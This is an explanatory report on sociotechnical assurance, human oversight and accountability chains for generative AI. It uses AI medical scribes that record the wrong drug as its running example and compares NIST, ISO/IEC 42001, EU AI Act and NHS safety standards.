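# Sociotechnical Assurance of Generative AI: Human Oversight and Accountability Chains

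## What assurance, oversight and accountability mean for generative AI

Sociotechnical assurance is the practice of giving others confidence, justified by evidence, that an AI system meets stated requirements in actual use. "Sociotechnical" means that the technology, the people who use it and the organisation around them are treated as one system. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. Most schemes for assuring it rely on people who check the output and can stop the system, and on a chain of named parties who are accountable for what the system does.

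Both supports are easy to see when a doctor uses an AI scribe, a product that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note with generative AI. Suppose a family doctor chooses a drug and says its name aloud, but the draft names a different one. If the doctor looks over the draft, misses the error and signs, the wrong name becomes part of the patient's record, and the next doctor to open the file has no particular reason to doubt it.

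In the Canadian province of Ontario, this error appeared in procurement testing, before any patient was involved. The province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, had vendors run their scribes on simulated consultations. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 products the agency later approved recorded a drug other than the one prescribed. The test does not give an error rate for real clinics, where a doctor might have corrected the draft.

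The doctor had the last chance to catch the wrong name, but the clinic decided how much time the doctor had to check, the vendor chose the model, and the agency put the product on its list. Who should have caught the error and who is accountable for it are separate questions, because the person best placed to notice an error at the last moment may have had no power to make it less likely.

### Assurance, testing, audit and certification

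The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results and communicating them to whoever has to decide whether to rely on the system. The guide also distinguishes trust from justified trust, since a doctor can trust an untrustworthy AI scribe and a clinic can turn down a trustworthy one. Assurance is meant to produce justified trust, which rests on reliable evidence.

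Software engineers have a stricter definition. The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The claim has to be a true-or-false statement about a defined property, with limits on the property's values and on the uncertainty, and it has to state the duration and conditions under which it applies. "The scribe is accurate" does not meet these requirements. An invented example that comes closer, and that could be shown to be false, is that the draft names the prescribed drug correctly at least 999 times in 1,000 in English-language consultations recorded on the clinic's own tablets with the current version of the model.

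The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on technology policy, adopted the phrase "justified confidence" in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) and added that the system must work as claimed "in context". This matters for a scribe, which has to work with background noise, accents and doctors who are running late.

Testing, audit and certification all contribute to assurance, and people often use the words interchangeably. A test produces evidence. For example, someone might play the scribe fifty recordings and count the wrong drug names. An audit evaluates performance or process against openly stated criteria, and NTIA uses the word only for independent evaluations. An auditor may only verify the vendor's claims, or may judge the product more broadly. Certification formally confirms that a product, process or person meets set requirements.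 The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "accreditation" for assessing whether organisations that certify, test and inspect are competent. A system's developer can carry out assurance work, and so can its deployer, the organisation that puts the product to use. Third-party assurance comes from a body independent of both.

A clinic can hold all of this evidence and still lack assurance. Fifty clean recordings show little if the clinic's patients have accents that are missing from them, and an information security certificate has no bearing on drug names. Someone has to explain how the evidence supports the claim. An assurance case sets out that explanation in writing, with the evidence attached, so that an outsider can examine it.

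### Why a safety control includes people

Ontario's AI scribes came with a safety control. OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors use digital tools, issued guidelines on manually reviewing the drafted notes, but it is unclear how much control guidelines provide.

In *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase*, published in The Regulatory Review, Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School concludes that "the control is itself a sociotechnical system". A smoke detector's alert is useful only if the building has an evacuation plan and somebody can put the fire out. A sensor that registers a loss of performance in an aircraft engine helps only if a maintenance team reads it and acts. For an AI scribe that drafts a doctor's notes, the control consists of the doctor, the screen that displays the draft, the minutes between patients, and a colleague who takes reports of recurring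 errors and can get the product fixed or switched off. If the clinic fills those minutes with another appointment, it loses most of the control, even though the guideline requiring the doctor to check the draft is still in force.

Kroll's second argument concerns what a buyer can specify. Safety is what engineers call a non-functional property, a judgement about how a system performs in general that no single test can settle. Similarly, no test can prove that a program is free of security holes, although one working exploit proves that it has one. The case for its security therefore has to rest on how the developers designed and built it and, in practice, on ongoing work to find and repair flaws. Kroll fears that a framework of separate requirements, each with its own fix, will "create the illusion of control". The example is a tool that ranks women's CVs below men's because the company has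 promoted fewer women in the past, a disparity that adjusting the scores does not correct.

Kroll argues by analogy with bridges, aviation and medicine, which had decades to build their programmes, and offers no measurements showing that AI programmes work better than lists of requirements. Kroll also grants that requirements can capture important features of a system. Still, it seems hard to dispute that a safety claim about a scribe is incomplete until it specifies who reviews the draft and under what conditions.

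In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind reach a similar position on model testing. They sort evaluations into three layers, each adding more context. For an AI scribe, the capability layer would cover how often the model writes the wrong drug, and the human interaction layer would cover whether doctors notice. The systemic impact layer would cover what happens to medical records across a health service once most notes begin as machine drafts. They consider capability tests critical but insufficient, because whether a capability causes harm depends on who uses it and for what.

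### What an overseer does

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. The person assigned this work is the overseer. A patient who happens to notice the wrong drug at the pharmacy counter averts harm but isn't part of oversight, because nobody assigned them to check. The overseer can also be the user, like the doctor with the AI scribe, or someone else, like the bank employee who oversees a chatbot that customers use.

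Human oversight takes different forms. A doctor who signs AI-drafted notes approves each output before it takes effect. Other overseers supervise a system that acts without waiting for their approval, but they can interrupt it. For example, a clinic might let an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps using software tools, send referral letters while a clerk watches the queue and can halt it. Others review aggregate performance, perhaps by checking two hundred signed notes a month for patterns, and seldom see an output in time to stop it. The Regulatory Review essay describes large-scale review of this kind at companies that rank web pages or match advertisements to viewers, where whole teams monitor the analytics and may collect and label new data to check that the system still behaves as it should.

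These arrangements have different effects for the patient with the wrong drug. Approval can keep the error out of the record if the doctor notices it. The power to interrupt helps if somebody sees the problem while the system is still running. Reviewing a monthly sample comes too late for this patient, but it might reveal that the scribe confuses two drugs with similar names. A doctor who has seen the mistake only once would probably attribute it to chance. A rule that calls for "human oversight" without saying which kind therefore leaves most of the design undecided.

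Organisations sometimes ask the overseer for an attestation, a recorded statement that the overseer has reviewed and accepted an output. Ontario's doctors did not have to make one when using the AI scribe software. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors build in a compulsory sign-off, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether that is feasible. An attestation shows who accepted a note, but not how carefully they read it.

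### Two senses of "accountability chain"

In its everyday sense, an accountability chain is the series of parties that connects a system's development to its effects. For a typical AI scribe, one company develops the language model and another builds the product on top of it. Both are developers, which EU law calls "providers". In Ontario the next link is Supply Ontario, which qualified the vendors in consultation with OntarioMD, Ontario Health and the Ministry of Health. The ministry also paid for part of the programme. The clinic, as deployer, comes next, followed by the doctor. Clinics may also buy a scribe that is not on the approved list, in which case the chain does not include the public agencies.

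Accountability requires more than a list of names. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the relevant parties must be able to assure others that their systems are worthy of trust, and must "face consequences when they are not". The agency cites the philosophers Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who describe accountability as a relation in which one party must justify its conduct to another, who supervises, questions and judges it. Each link in an accountability chain can be examined for this relation. A patient can question the doctor, and a clinic can question the vendor as far as its contract allows, but hardly any patient could name the company that trained the model, let alone demand an explanation from it.

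In the other sense, which comes from NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), the links in the chain are activities. The first is providing information through documentation, disclosures and access to the system. This information supports independent evaluation, such as audits and red-teaming (organised attempts to make a system fail). Evaluation then contributes to consequences through liability, regulation or the market. Each step depends on the one before it, and a chain that stops early achieves little. NTIA observes, for example, that disclosure alone does not make anyone accountable.

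In Ontario's procurement of AI scribes, the accountability chain broke at the last step. Vendors supplied the information by submitting notes that their scribes had drafted, and medical professionals from outside the vendors evaluated the notes and recorded the errors. But Supply Ontario had set no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor whose scribe had recorded the wrong drug could still join the approved list if its total score was high enough.

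NTIA focuses on developers and deployers as the most relevant targets for policy, although it accepts that end users can also cause harm. A doctor employed by a clinic is therefore peripheral to this approach, even though the doctor's signature is the last check on the note.

The report is now best read as a historical statement of US policy. NTIA published it in March 2024, after receiving more than 1,400 public comments, and tied some of its recommendations to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Another order (Federal Register, 2025) required presidential advisers to review every action taken under the rescinded one. It is unclear whether the review covered this report, because NTIA had begun its inquiry in April 2023, six months before Biden signed the order. The report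 was still on the agency's website in April 2026, with no notice of withdrawal.

### Why generated text is harder to assure

Much of this vocabulary is older than generative AI and better suited to classifiers, which pick from a fixed set of labels. A hospital can test a classifier that marks photographs of skin as suspicious or harmless by running it on photographs with known diagnoses and counting the mistakes. But a consultation has no single correct note. Two good notes may share hardly a sentence, so a qualified reader has to judge each one, which is slow and expensive. Ontario's evaluators used two simulated recordings, which cover very little of what patients bring to a doctor. A vendor could instead have the notes assessed by an AI judge, a language model that evaluates another AI system's output, but the judge would also need assurance.

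The errors also read like correct sentences. The Alberta Doctors' Digest's *Beware of silent mistakes of ambient scribes* gives the example of a patient with a painful right knee whose polished note records pain in the left one. The mistake carries over to an X-ray requisition and then to a surgical referral. Some notes in Ontario's test included "no masses found", an ordinary phrase in a medical note, when nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

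Omissions are even harder to spot. Some of Ontario's scribes dropped details about the simulated patient's mental health. A doctor who checks a draft line by line can find a missing detail only by remembering the conversation or playing it back.

A vendor that runs its scribe as an online service can replace the underlying model without telling the clinic. A claim tested on the old model would then no longer meet one of its stated conditions, and nobody at the clinic would know that the evidence was out of date. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary offers limited help because its scope excludes assurance for services that are operated and managed on an ongoing basis, as many scribes are.

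Finally, a general language model has no fixed use. A model that drafts notes can also write referral letters, summarise a long file or suggest a treatment. Doctors may try all of these, and evidence about one use transfers poorly to another. Weidinger and colleagues make context part of the evaluation for similar reasons, but a developer cannot test every context in advance.

Classifiers share some of these problems, since vendors update them too and hospitals use them on patients unlike those they were tested on. A scribe is among the easier generative systems to check, because its notes are supposed to reflect a real conversation, and the clinic may have kept the recording. A system that drafts legal advice or a treatment plan has no such original to compare against.

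People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what makes assurance work. Some favour human oversight, provided that organisations design it well. Others would hold the organisations responsible, because they set the conditions in which overseers work. A third group, drawing on safety engineering, calls for structured arguments and independent checks. Critics respond that oversight and audit can legitimise systems that remain unsafe. They disagree on four questions for which there is relevant evidence: whether reviewers catch errors in generated text, whether organisations carry out assurance requirements and find faults by doing so, whether oversight still works at high speed and volume, and whether those who could have prevented the harm are held responsible.

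## What the frameworks contain and require

Several assurance frameworks call for much the same work. A clinic adopting an AI scribe would have to describe how it will use the system, assess the risks, test the system, assign roles, oversee its use, keep records, report incidents, allow outside review and be ready to withdraw the system. The frameworks differ in who has to do this work, and several of them carry no penalty if nobody does it.

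### The parts that recur

The first step is to define the system's scope, because every later claim depends on it. This means writing down what the system is for, who will use it and where, which EU law calls the "intended purpose". An organisation with several systems also needs an inventory. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a generative AI supplement to the US standards institute's general framework, suggests that each entry include the underlying model and its version, known problems and the human oversight roles. Such an entry could at least help a clinic notice that its vendor has replaced the model.

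Risk assessment produces a register, which safety engineers call a hazard log. Each entry lists a possible harm, its causes, the measures against it and the person responsible for managing it. Testing produces a report, which should inform the decision whether to deploy. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and apply them when making that decision, but Supply Ontario had a test report and no threshold.

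Organisations assign roles internally by recording who holds each role and what that person may decide, and they assign roles to each other by contract. NIST suggests contracts that specify quality standards and let the buyer evaluate the supplier's processes. Human oversight needs a procedure that sets out who checks which outputs, when, and with what power to reject them, as well as a screen where reviewers can check and reject outputs. Some organisations add an attestation for each output.

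Records include logs of the system's operation, technical documentation and test history. After an incident, someone sends a report to the people who can act on it. NIST's suggested minimum for that report includes the system, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. It has no separate field for what the overseer saw or how long they had to review it. A clinic that wants to know why a doctor failed to notice the wrong drug would have to add this information.

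An outside review ends in a report or a certificate, and a buyer should check who carried out the review. NTIA uses the word "audit" only for independent evaluations, but the draft European standard in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) also allows internal audits, which an organisation can conduct on itself.

Organizations need to plan how they would withdraw an AI system long before they have to do so. NIST suggests that they plan how to halt any system that poses an unacceptable risk, set a protocol for deactivating it, and consider data retention and other systems that depend on it. With an AI scribe, finding the notes it has already got wrong is harder than switching it off.

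### Voluntary frameworks

NIST groups its suggestions under the numbered outcomes of its general framework. GOVERN 3.2 concerns policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight". A human-AI configuration is a way for a person and an AI system to work together. Its risks include automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output that they would have found to be wrong if they had checked it themselves.

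NIST lists five actions under this outcome:

- Back up oversight with independent evaluations, in proportion to the risk.
- Consider adjusting roles over the life of a large or complex system, for example in testing, content moderation and incident response.
- Define acceptable uses, including the kinds of query that an application should refuse.
- Set policies for user feedback, with thorough instructions and any means of recourse.
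- Carry out threat modelling, which means working out in advance what could go wrong or who might attack the system.

None of the five oversight actions deals with the overseer's time, training or authority to overrule the system. A clinic could complete them all and still leave a doctor thirty seconds to read each draft. This is partly because the working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, the provenance of content, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, and partly because NIST expects organisations to use the profile alongside its general framework and playbook. NIST wrote the profile under the executive order that President Trump later rescinded, but the profile was voluntary from the start.

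ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for organisations rather than products. An organisation must have an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that direct its work with AI. It must assess its risks and the possible effects of its systems on individuals and society, then select controls. It records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it chose and why it left others out. It must also carry out internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals.

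A scribe's vendor or a clinic could adopt ISO/IEC 42001. Either could also pay a certification body to confirm that it meets the standard, although the standard does not require this. The certificate would be evidence that the organisation follows its routines, but a doctor could not learn from it how often the scribe writes down the wrong drug.

Europe has a newer standard of the same general type, EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It is the first standard that CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have produced in support of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires developers of high-risk systems to have. The CEN draft from October 2025 covers suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, and an annex shows which clauses correspond to ISO/IEC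 42001. The two standards are not interchangeable, because "quality" in the European draft means compliance with every AI Act requirement that applies to developers, whereas an organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives.

Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists the European standard as entering into force on 14 October 2026. "Entering into force" is slightly misleading, because developers can comply with the Act by other means. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

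### The overseer in the AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two main ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs third-party assessment.

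*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest aim, because a doctor who knows about automation bias can still miss a wrong drug name at the end of a long clinic.

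*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the article sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Article 14 fixes the number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

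Article 26 also covers several of the recurring parts. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the developer. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and an employer must tell workers before introducing such a system at work. All these duties fall on the organisation. Neither article gives the individual overseer a legal duty, though a doctor's professional duties still apply.

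### When a deployer becomes the developer

A hospital can legally become the developer of an AI system without writing any software. According to *Article 25*, in the European Commission's amended text, this happens if the hospital puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that buys a general chatbot and uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first would take on the developer's duties, because Annex III lists emergency triage as high-risk.

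The original developer must then cooperate. Article 25, as amended in July 2026, specifies that this means providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original developer doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The hospital would then have a developer's duties without knowing the system as a developer would, which seems a poor way to share responsibility.

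Article 25 also requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and help the developer needs to comply. The amendment added AI models to the list of supplies covered. If a scribe were high-risk, its vendor would need such an agreement with the company that supplies its language model, but the clinic would not be a party to it.

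*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. A scribe might combine one company's speech recognition with another's language model and reach the clinic inside a third company's medical records software. Each link would need its own agreement, and the vendor would have to work out which supplier had caused an error before it could use any of those agreements.

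### What binds now

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. The legislators attributed the delay to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

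If a developer sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Scribe vendors can replace their language models often, so whether the duties apply to an existing scribe will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

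The parts of the AI Act that apply in December 2026 include bans on certain practices and a duty on developers of systems that generate text, images or sound to mark the output as artificial, with some exceptions. Developers and deployers must also take measures to support "AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union weakened the literacy duty in the same regulation. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could, but now they do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. For most overseers in the EU, these literacy measures are the only training the Act currently requires.

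The high-risk duties may also never apply to a scribe. Annex III has no entry for clinical notes, so a scribe would have to qualify as high-risk through medical device law. A product that only transcribes and formats speech may fall outside that law, while one that suggests a diagnosis probably falls within it. The Omnibus makes it harder to classify a scribe built into a larger device. Systems used solely for convenience or service efficiency do not count as safety components, but systems whose failure would endanger health do, so a vendor could rely on the first rule and an injured patient on the second.

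### The draft European standard on oversight

A separate European standard may supply some of the detail that Article 14 lacks. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft prEN 18229-3, divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A doctor who approves every note before it takes effect doesn't clearly fit any of these, although retrospective review is perhaps the closest.

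The draft's table of contents goes well beyond Article 14. It lists clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers and cases where nobody could intervene in real time, which is a common problem with agents. The Act mentions awareness of automation bias, and the draft adds a clause on testing for it. The part on measures for deployers includes a clause titled "Limitations on residual risk". If this clause limits how much risk a developer can leave for a deployer's staff to catch, it could matter more to a scribe's users than any stop button.

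DIN describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it would affect a clinic mostly through the product and its instructions. The public enquiry in Germany closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. A formal vote normally follows the enquiry, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If the oversight standard follows this procedure, an objection that the clause on overload is too weak would not change the first edition.

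Two related standards are also in draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the companion part on logging, went out for enquiry in May 2026. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 42105, gives guidance on human oversight.

### England's two safety cases

England's binding rules for health software predate generative scribes. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their systems. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, the Health and Social Care Act 2012 requires compliance with both.

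The two standards have the same structure. Each organisation appoints a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, who is responsible for the safety work. The officer does not oversee individual notes and may never see one. The organisation also keeps a hazard log, which it updates as it discovers new hazards or changes its controls, and produces a safety case, the health service's version of an assurance case.

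One product has two safety cases because neither the manufacturer nor the organisation using it knows enough to write the whole argument. A scribe's manufacturer can test the model on drug names, but it doesn't know how many patients a particular practice books in an hour. The practice knows that number but can't examine the model.

The link between the manufacturer's hazard log and the practice's safety case needs the most care. The log might list "note contains the wrong drug" as a hazard and "doctor reviews the draft" as a control. The manufacturer is assuming that this review happens in someone else's workplace, so the practice has to make sure it does and record the evidence in its own safety case. If the practice only copies the line from the log, both documents will contain the control, but nobody will have checked that it works.

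Both standards may soon change. NHS England consulted on revisions between 29 June and 11 September 2026, after holding 11 focus groups in 2025. It has also published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) for the information officers who lead adoption. The guidance's main document reached its third version in July 2026.

### Three layers of evaluation

These frameworks mostly settle who must do the work, but leave open much of what to measure. Weidinger and colleagues took up that problem in 2023, proposing evaluation at the layers of capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Their proposal was an early attempt at a sociotechnical method for evaluating generative AI, and it drew on an older engineering idea called system safety. Engineers had previously judged a whole system by combining assessments of how each component could fail. That method suited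 hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes. It works badly when people and software interact freely, because their interaction can cause harm even if every component works as intended.

In the main example, misinformation, the harm depends partly on whether the product labels its output as synthetic and on institutions such as fact-checkers, and a capability test covers neither. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once rather than in stages.

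Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the evaluations that existed by October 2023. Most were in the capability layer. Three quarters assessed text output, only four assessed audio, and none assessed video. Even the better-covered harms had large gaps. For example, 60 of the 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups dealt only with text. The survey included the evaluations that the team and its reviewers knew about, so it may have missed some, and its counts are now three years old.

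Later frameworks partly address the middle layer. NIST's profile treats human-AI configuration as a distinct risk and suggests measuring risk in the context of use. The draft European clause on testing for automation bias would go further, because a developer cannot run such a test without watching people use the system. The systemic layer is harder to turn into a duty. NIST mentions the danger that many organisations will depend on the same model and fail in the same way, but a single clinic cannot measure this risk, though a national health service might be able to.

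### The texts compared

| Text | Legal force in December 2026 | The overseer | Who is responsible | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Voluntary | Policies should define oversight roles; the five actions omit time, training and authority | The organisation that adopts it | Suggests independent evaluation in proportion to risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract demands it | The organisation chooses its own controls | The organisation and its top management | Optional certification; internal audits are compulsory for those who adopt it |
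| AI Act, Articles 14, 25 and 26 | Law, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Needs competence, training, authority and support, and the ability to override or stop the system | The developer for design; the deployer for staffing, monitoring and suspension | Depends on the system: products follow their own safety laws, and within Annex III only biometric systems can need an outside assessor |
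| DCB0129 | Binding in England | No special rules for AI; a user's check can be a control in the hazard log | The manufacturer, with a Clinical Safety Officer | No third-party certificate |
| DCB0160 | Binding in England | As above, but the organisation can show whether the check works locally | The organisation that uses the system, with its own Clinical Safety Officer | No third-party certificate |
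| Weidinger and colleagues | None; a research proposal | Studies how people use a system, whether or not anyone assigned them to oversee it | Proposes roles but imposes no duties | Not a requirement |

For an AI scribe in an English clinic, the binding texts are the two with no AI-specific provisions, and neither requires a third party to examine the product. This table lists no US equivalent, and US state laws on frontier developers cover the companies that train the most advanced models.

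### The parts filled in for a scribe

The following invented example shows how much a family practice in England has to decide for itself before it adopts an AI scribe.

The scope statement limits the scribe to drafting notes of face-to-face consultations in English. It excludes consultations through an interpreter, because the vendor has supplied no test results for them, and referral letters. A doctor who asks the scribe for a referral letter is outside the approved use, and the practice can either disable that function or test it.

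One entry in the hazard log reads "note names a drug other than the one prescribed". Possible causes include similar-sounding names, a noisy room and a doctor who changes their mind mid-sentence. The possible harm is that another doctor later relies on the note. The entry lists two controls, the vendor's testing and the doctor's review, and names the partner who will keep the entry up to date.

To test the scribe, the practice records mock consultations in its own rooms, using several accents and pairs of drug names that sound alike. It sets the pass mark before seeing any results. It also plants a few wrong drug names in drafts and asks doctors to review them in the time they usually have between patients. The first test belongs to the capability layer and the second to the human interaction layer. If the scribe passes but the doctors miss most of the planted errors, the practice can't honestly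 list their review as an effective control.

The practice's Clinical Safety Officer is responsible for the safety case. The contract names a contact for the vendor and requires the vendor to announce any change of model before it takes effect. Each doctor oversees their own notes. The screen shows every drug name beside the matching passage of the transcript, and the doctor confirms each one separately before signing. This takes longer than a single signature, so the practice lengthens its appointments by a minute. Without that minute, doctors would probably learn to confirm the names without checking them.

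The practice keeps the draft, the signed note and the model version so that it can later see what the doctor changed. The recording is the best evidence of what the doctor said, but it is also a sensitive record of everything else the patient said, so the practice decides to delete it after a fixed period.

When a pharmacist rings about an odd prescription history, the practice files an incident report that includes the model version and the time the doctor spent on the draft. The practice sends the report to both the Clinical Safety Officer and the vendor, since other practices may have the same problem. Twice a year, a doctor from another practice compares a sample of signed notes with recordings that patients have agreed to let the practice keep. No law requires this review, and it is the only check in the arrangement done by someone without a stake in the product.

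The withdrawal plan names who can switch the scribe off and when they must, such as after two confirmed drug errors in a month or a model change without notice. Doctors then go back to typing, which the practice rehearses one morning a quarter. The plan also includes a search of every note signed since the last successful test, because switching the scribe off does not remove errors already in the record.

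## The case for well-designed human oversight

Supporters of human oversight argue that it can work when organisations build in the conditions it depends on, and that it fails when they leave it to chance. Most don't claim that putting a person beside an AI system makes it safe. They accept that overseers often miss errors and sometimes add new ones, but they don't think this makes oversight useless, because in many of the failures nobody had really designed the oversight.

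According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), companies that sell consumer chatbots disclose that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check important information. This leaves oversight to chance, because it makes every user an overseer, usually one with no training and little idea which answers most need checking.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the alternative. Twenty researchers in computer science, psychology, law and related fields developed its framework at a week-long seminar in Germany in 2025. Its definition of oversight requires organisations to train overseers as well as assign them. Under the framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so signing every note would count for little unless fewer wrong notes reached patients.

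### Two layers and a loop

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job to be done, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules and constraints they work under. For an AI scribe in a family practice, these are the clinical note, the scribe, the doctor and the appointment schedule. The matching parts of the oversight layer are the job of reducing risk, the overseers, any technology that helps them and the organisation around them.

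This separation is most useful when one person belongs to both layers. A doctor with an AI scribe is both a user who wants the note finished and an overseer who has to make sure it's right. Gaube and colleagues treat these as two roles. A practice that plans only for the user role will probably leave no time in the doctor's schedule for checking notes.

Oversight is a loop with four steps. The overseer monitors the task layer, assesses the risk, decides what to do, and intervenes or deliberately leaves things alone. Any intervention changes the task layer, so the overseer goes back to monitoring. Suppose a doctor prescribes hydralazine, for high blood pressure, but the scribe's draft lists hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The doctor notices the error, judges that it could harm the patient, decides to correct it and changes the word. The correction protects that patient, but the scribe may make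 the same mistake with others.

For this reason the framework has at least three layers of oversight, each with its own loop. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when the doctor dealt with the wrong drug. Systemic oversight uses patterns across many outputs to change the system, the training or the workflow. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Information also passes between the layers. If the doctor reports the wrong drug, the practice's Clinical Safety Officer may find that three colleagues have reported the same swap, and can press the vendor for a fix that no individual doctor could obtain.

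The boundary between the systemic and compliance layers is rather thin. In one of the framework's examples of compliance oversight, a hospital officer uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model, which systemic overseers can also do. The difference is that a systemic overseer asks whether the scribe performs well enough, while a compliance officer asks whether somebody has broken a rule or a contract.

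### How much oversight should achieve

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if an AI scribe cannot follow a noisy consultation, the doctor types the note. This works only if someone realises that the limit has been reached. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls it a flawed assumption that systems will hand over difficult cases by themselves. Many systems can't reliably detect when a case is beyond their competence, and some have no way to pass a case to a person even when they register high uncertainty.

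Error detection is harder because the system appears to be working. The doctor receives a complete, well-written note and has to find the wrong drug in it. The most demanding level is synergy, in which the overseer corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones unchanged, well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone. A doctor who catches every wrong drug but also rewrites forty accurate notes a week, introducing a few small errors, has achieved error detection but not synergy.

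Most arguments about whether oversight "works" would go better if people said which level they meant. A clinic may need only a dependable handover for appointment reminders, but it needs error detection for drug names.

### What an overseer needs

In the framework, monitoring requires the overseer to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If the vendor deletes the recording as soon as the scribe has drafted the note, the doctor can check the draft only against memory, however carefully they read. If the recording is available but takes four clicks to open, few doctors will hear any discrepancy with the draft. Interpretation can fail even when people check carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

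Overseers can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and if a suitable action is feasible within the time and cost the situation allows. Formal authority alone is not enough. EDPS describes a profiling algorithm that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

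The framework builds on an earlier and more philosophical account. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person would need in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option". So is editing a prescription that the pharmacy has already filled.
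- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

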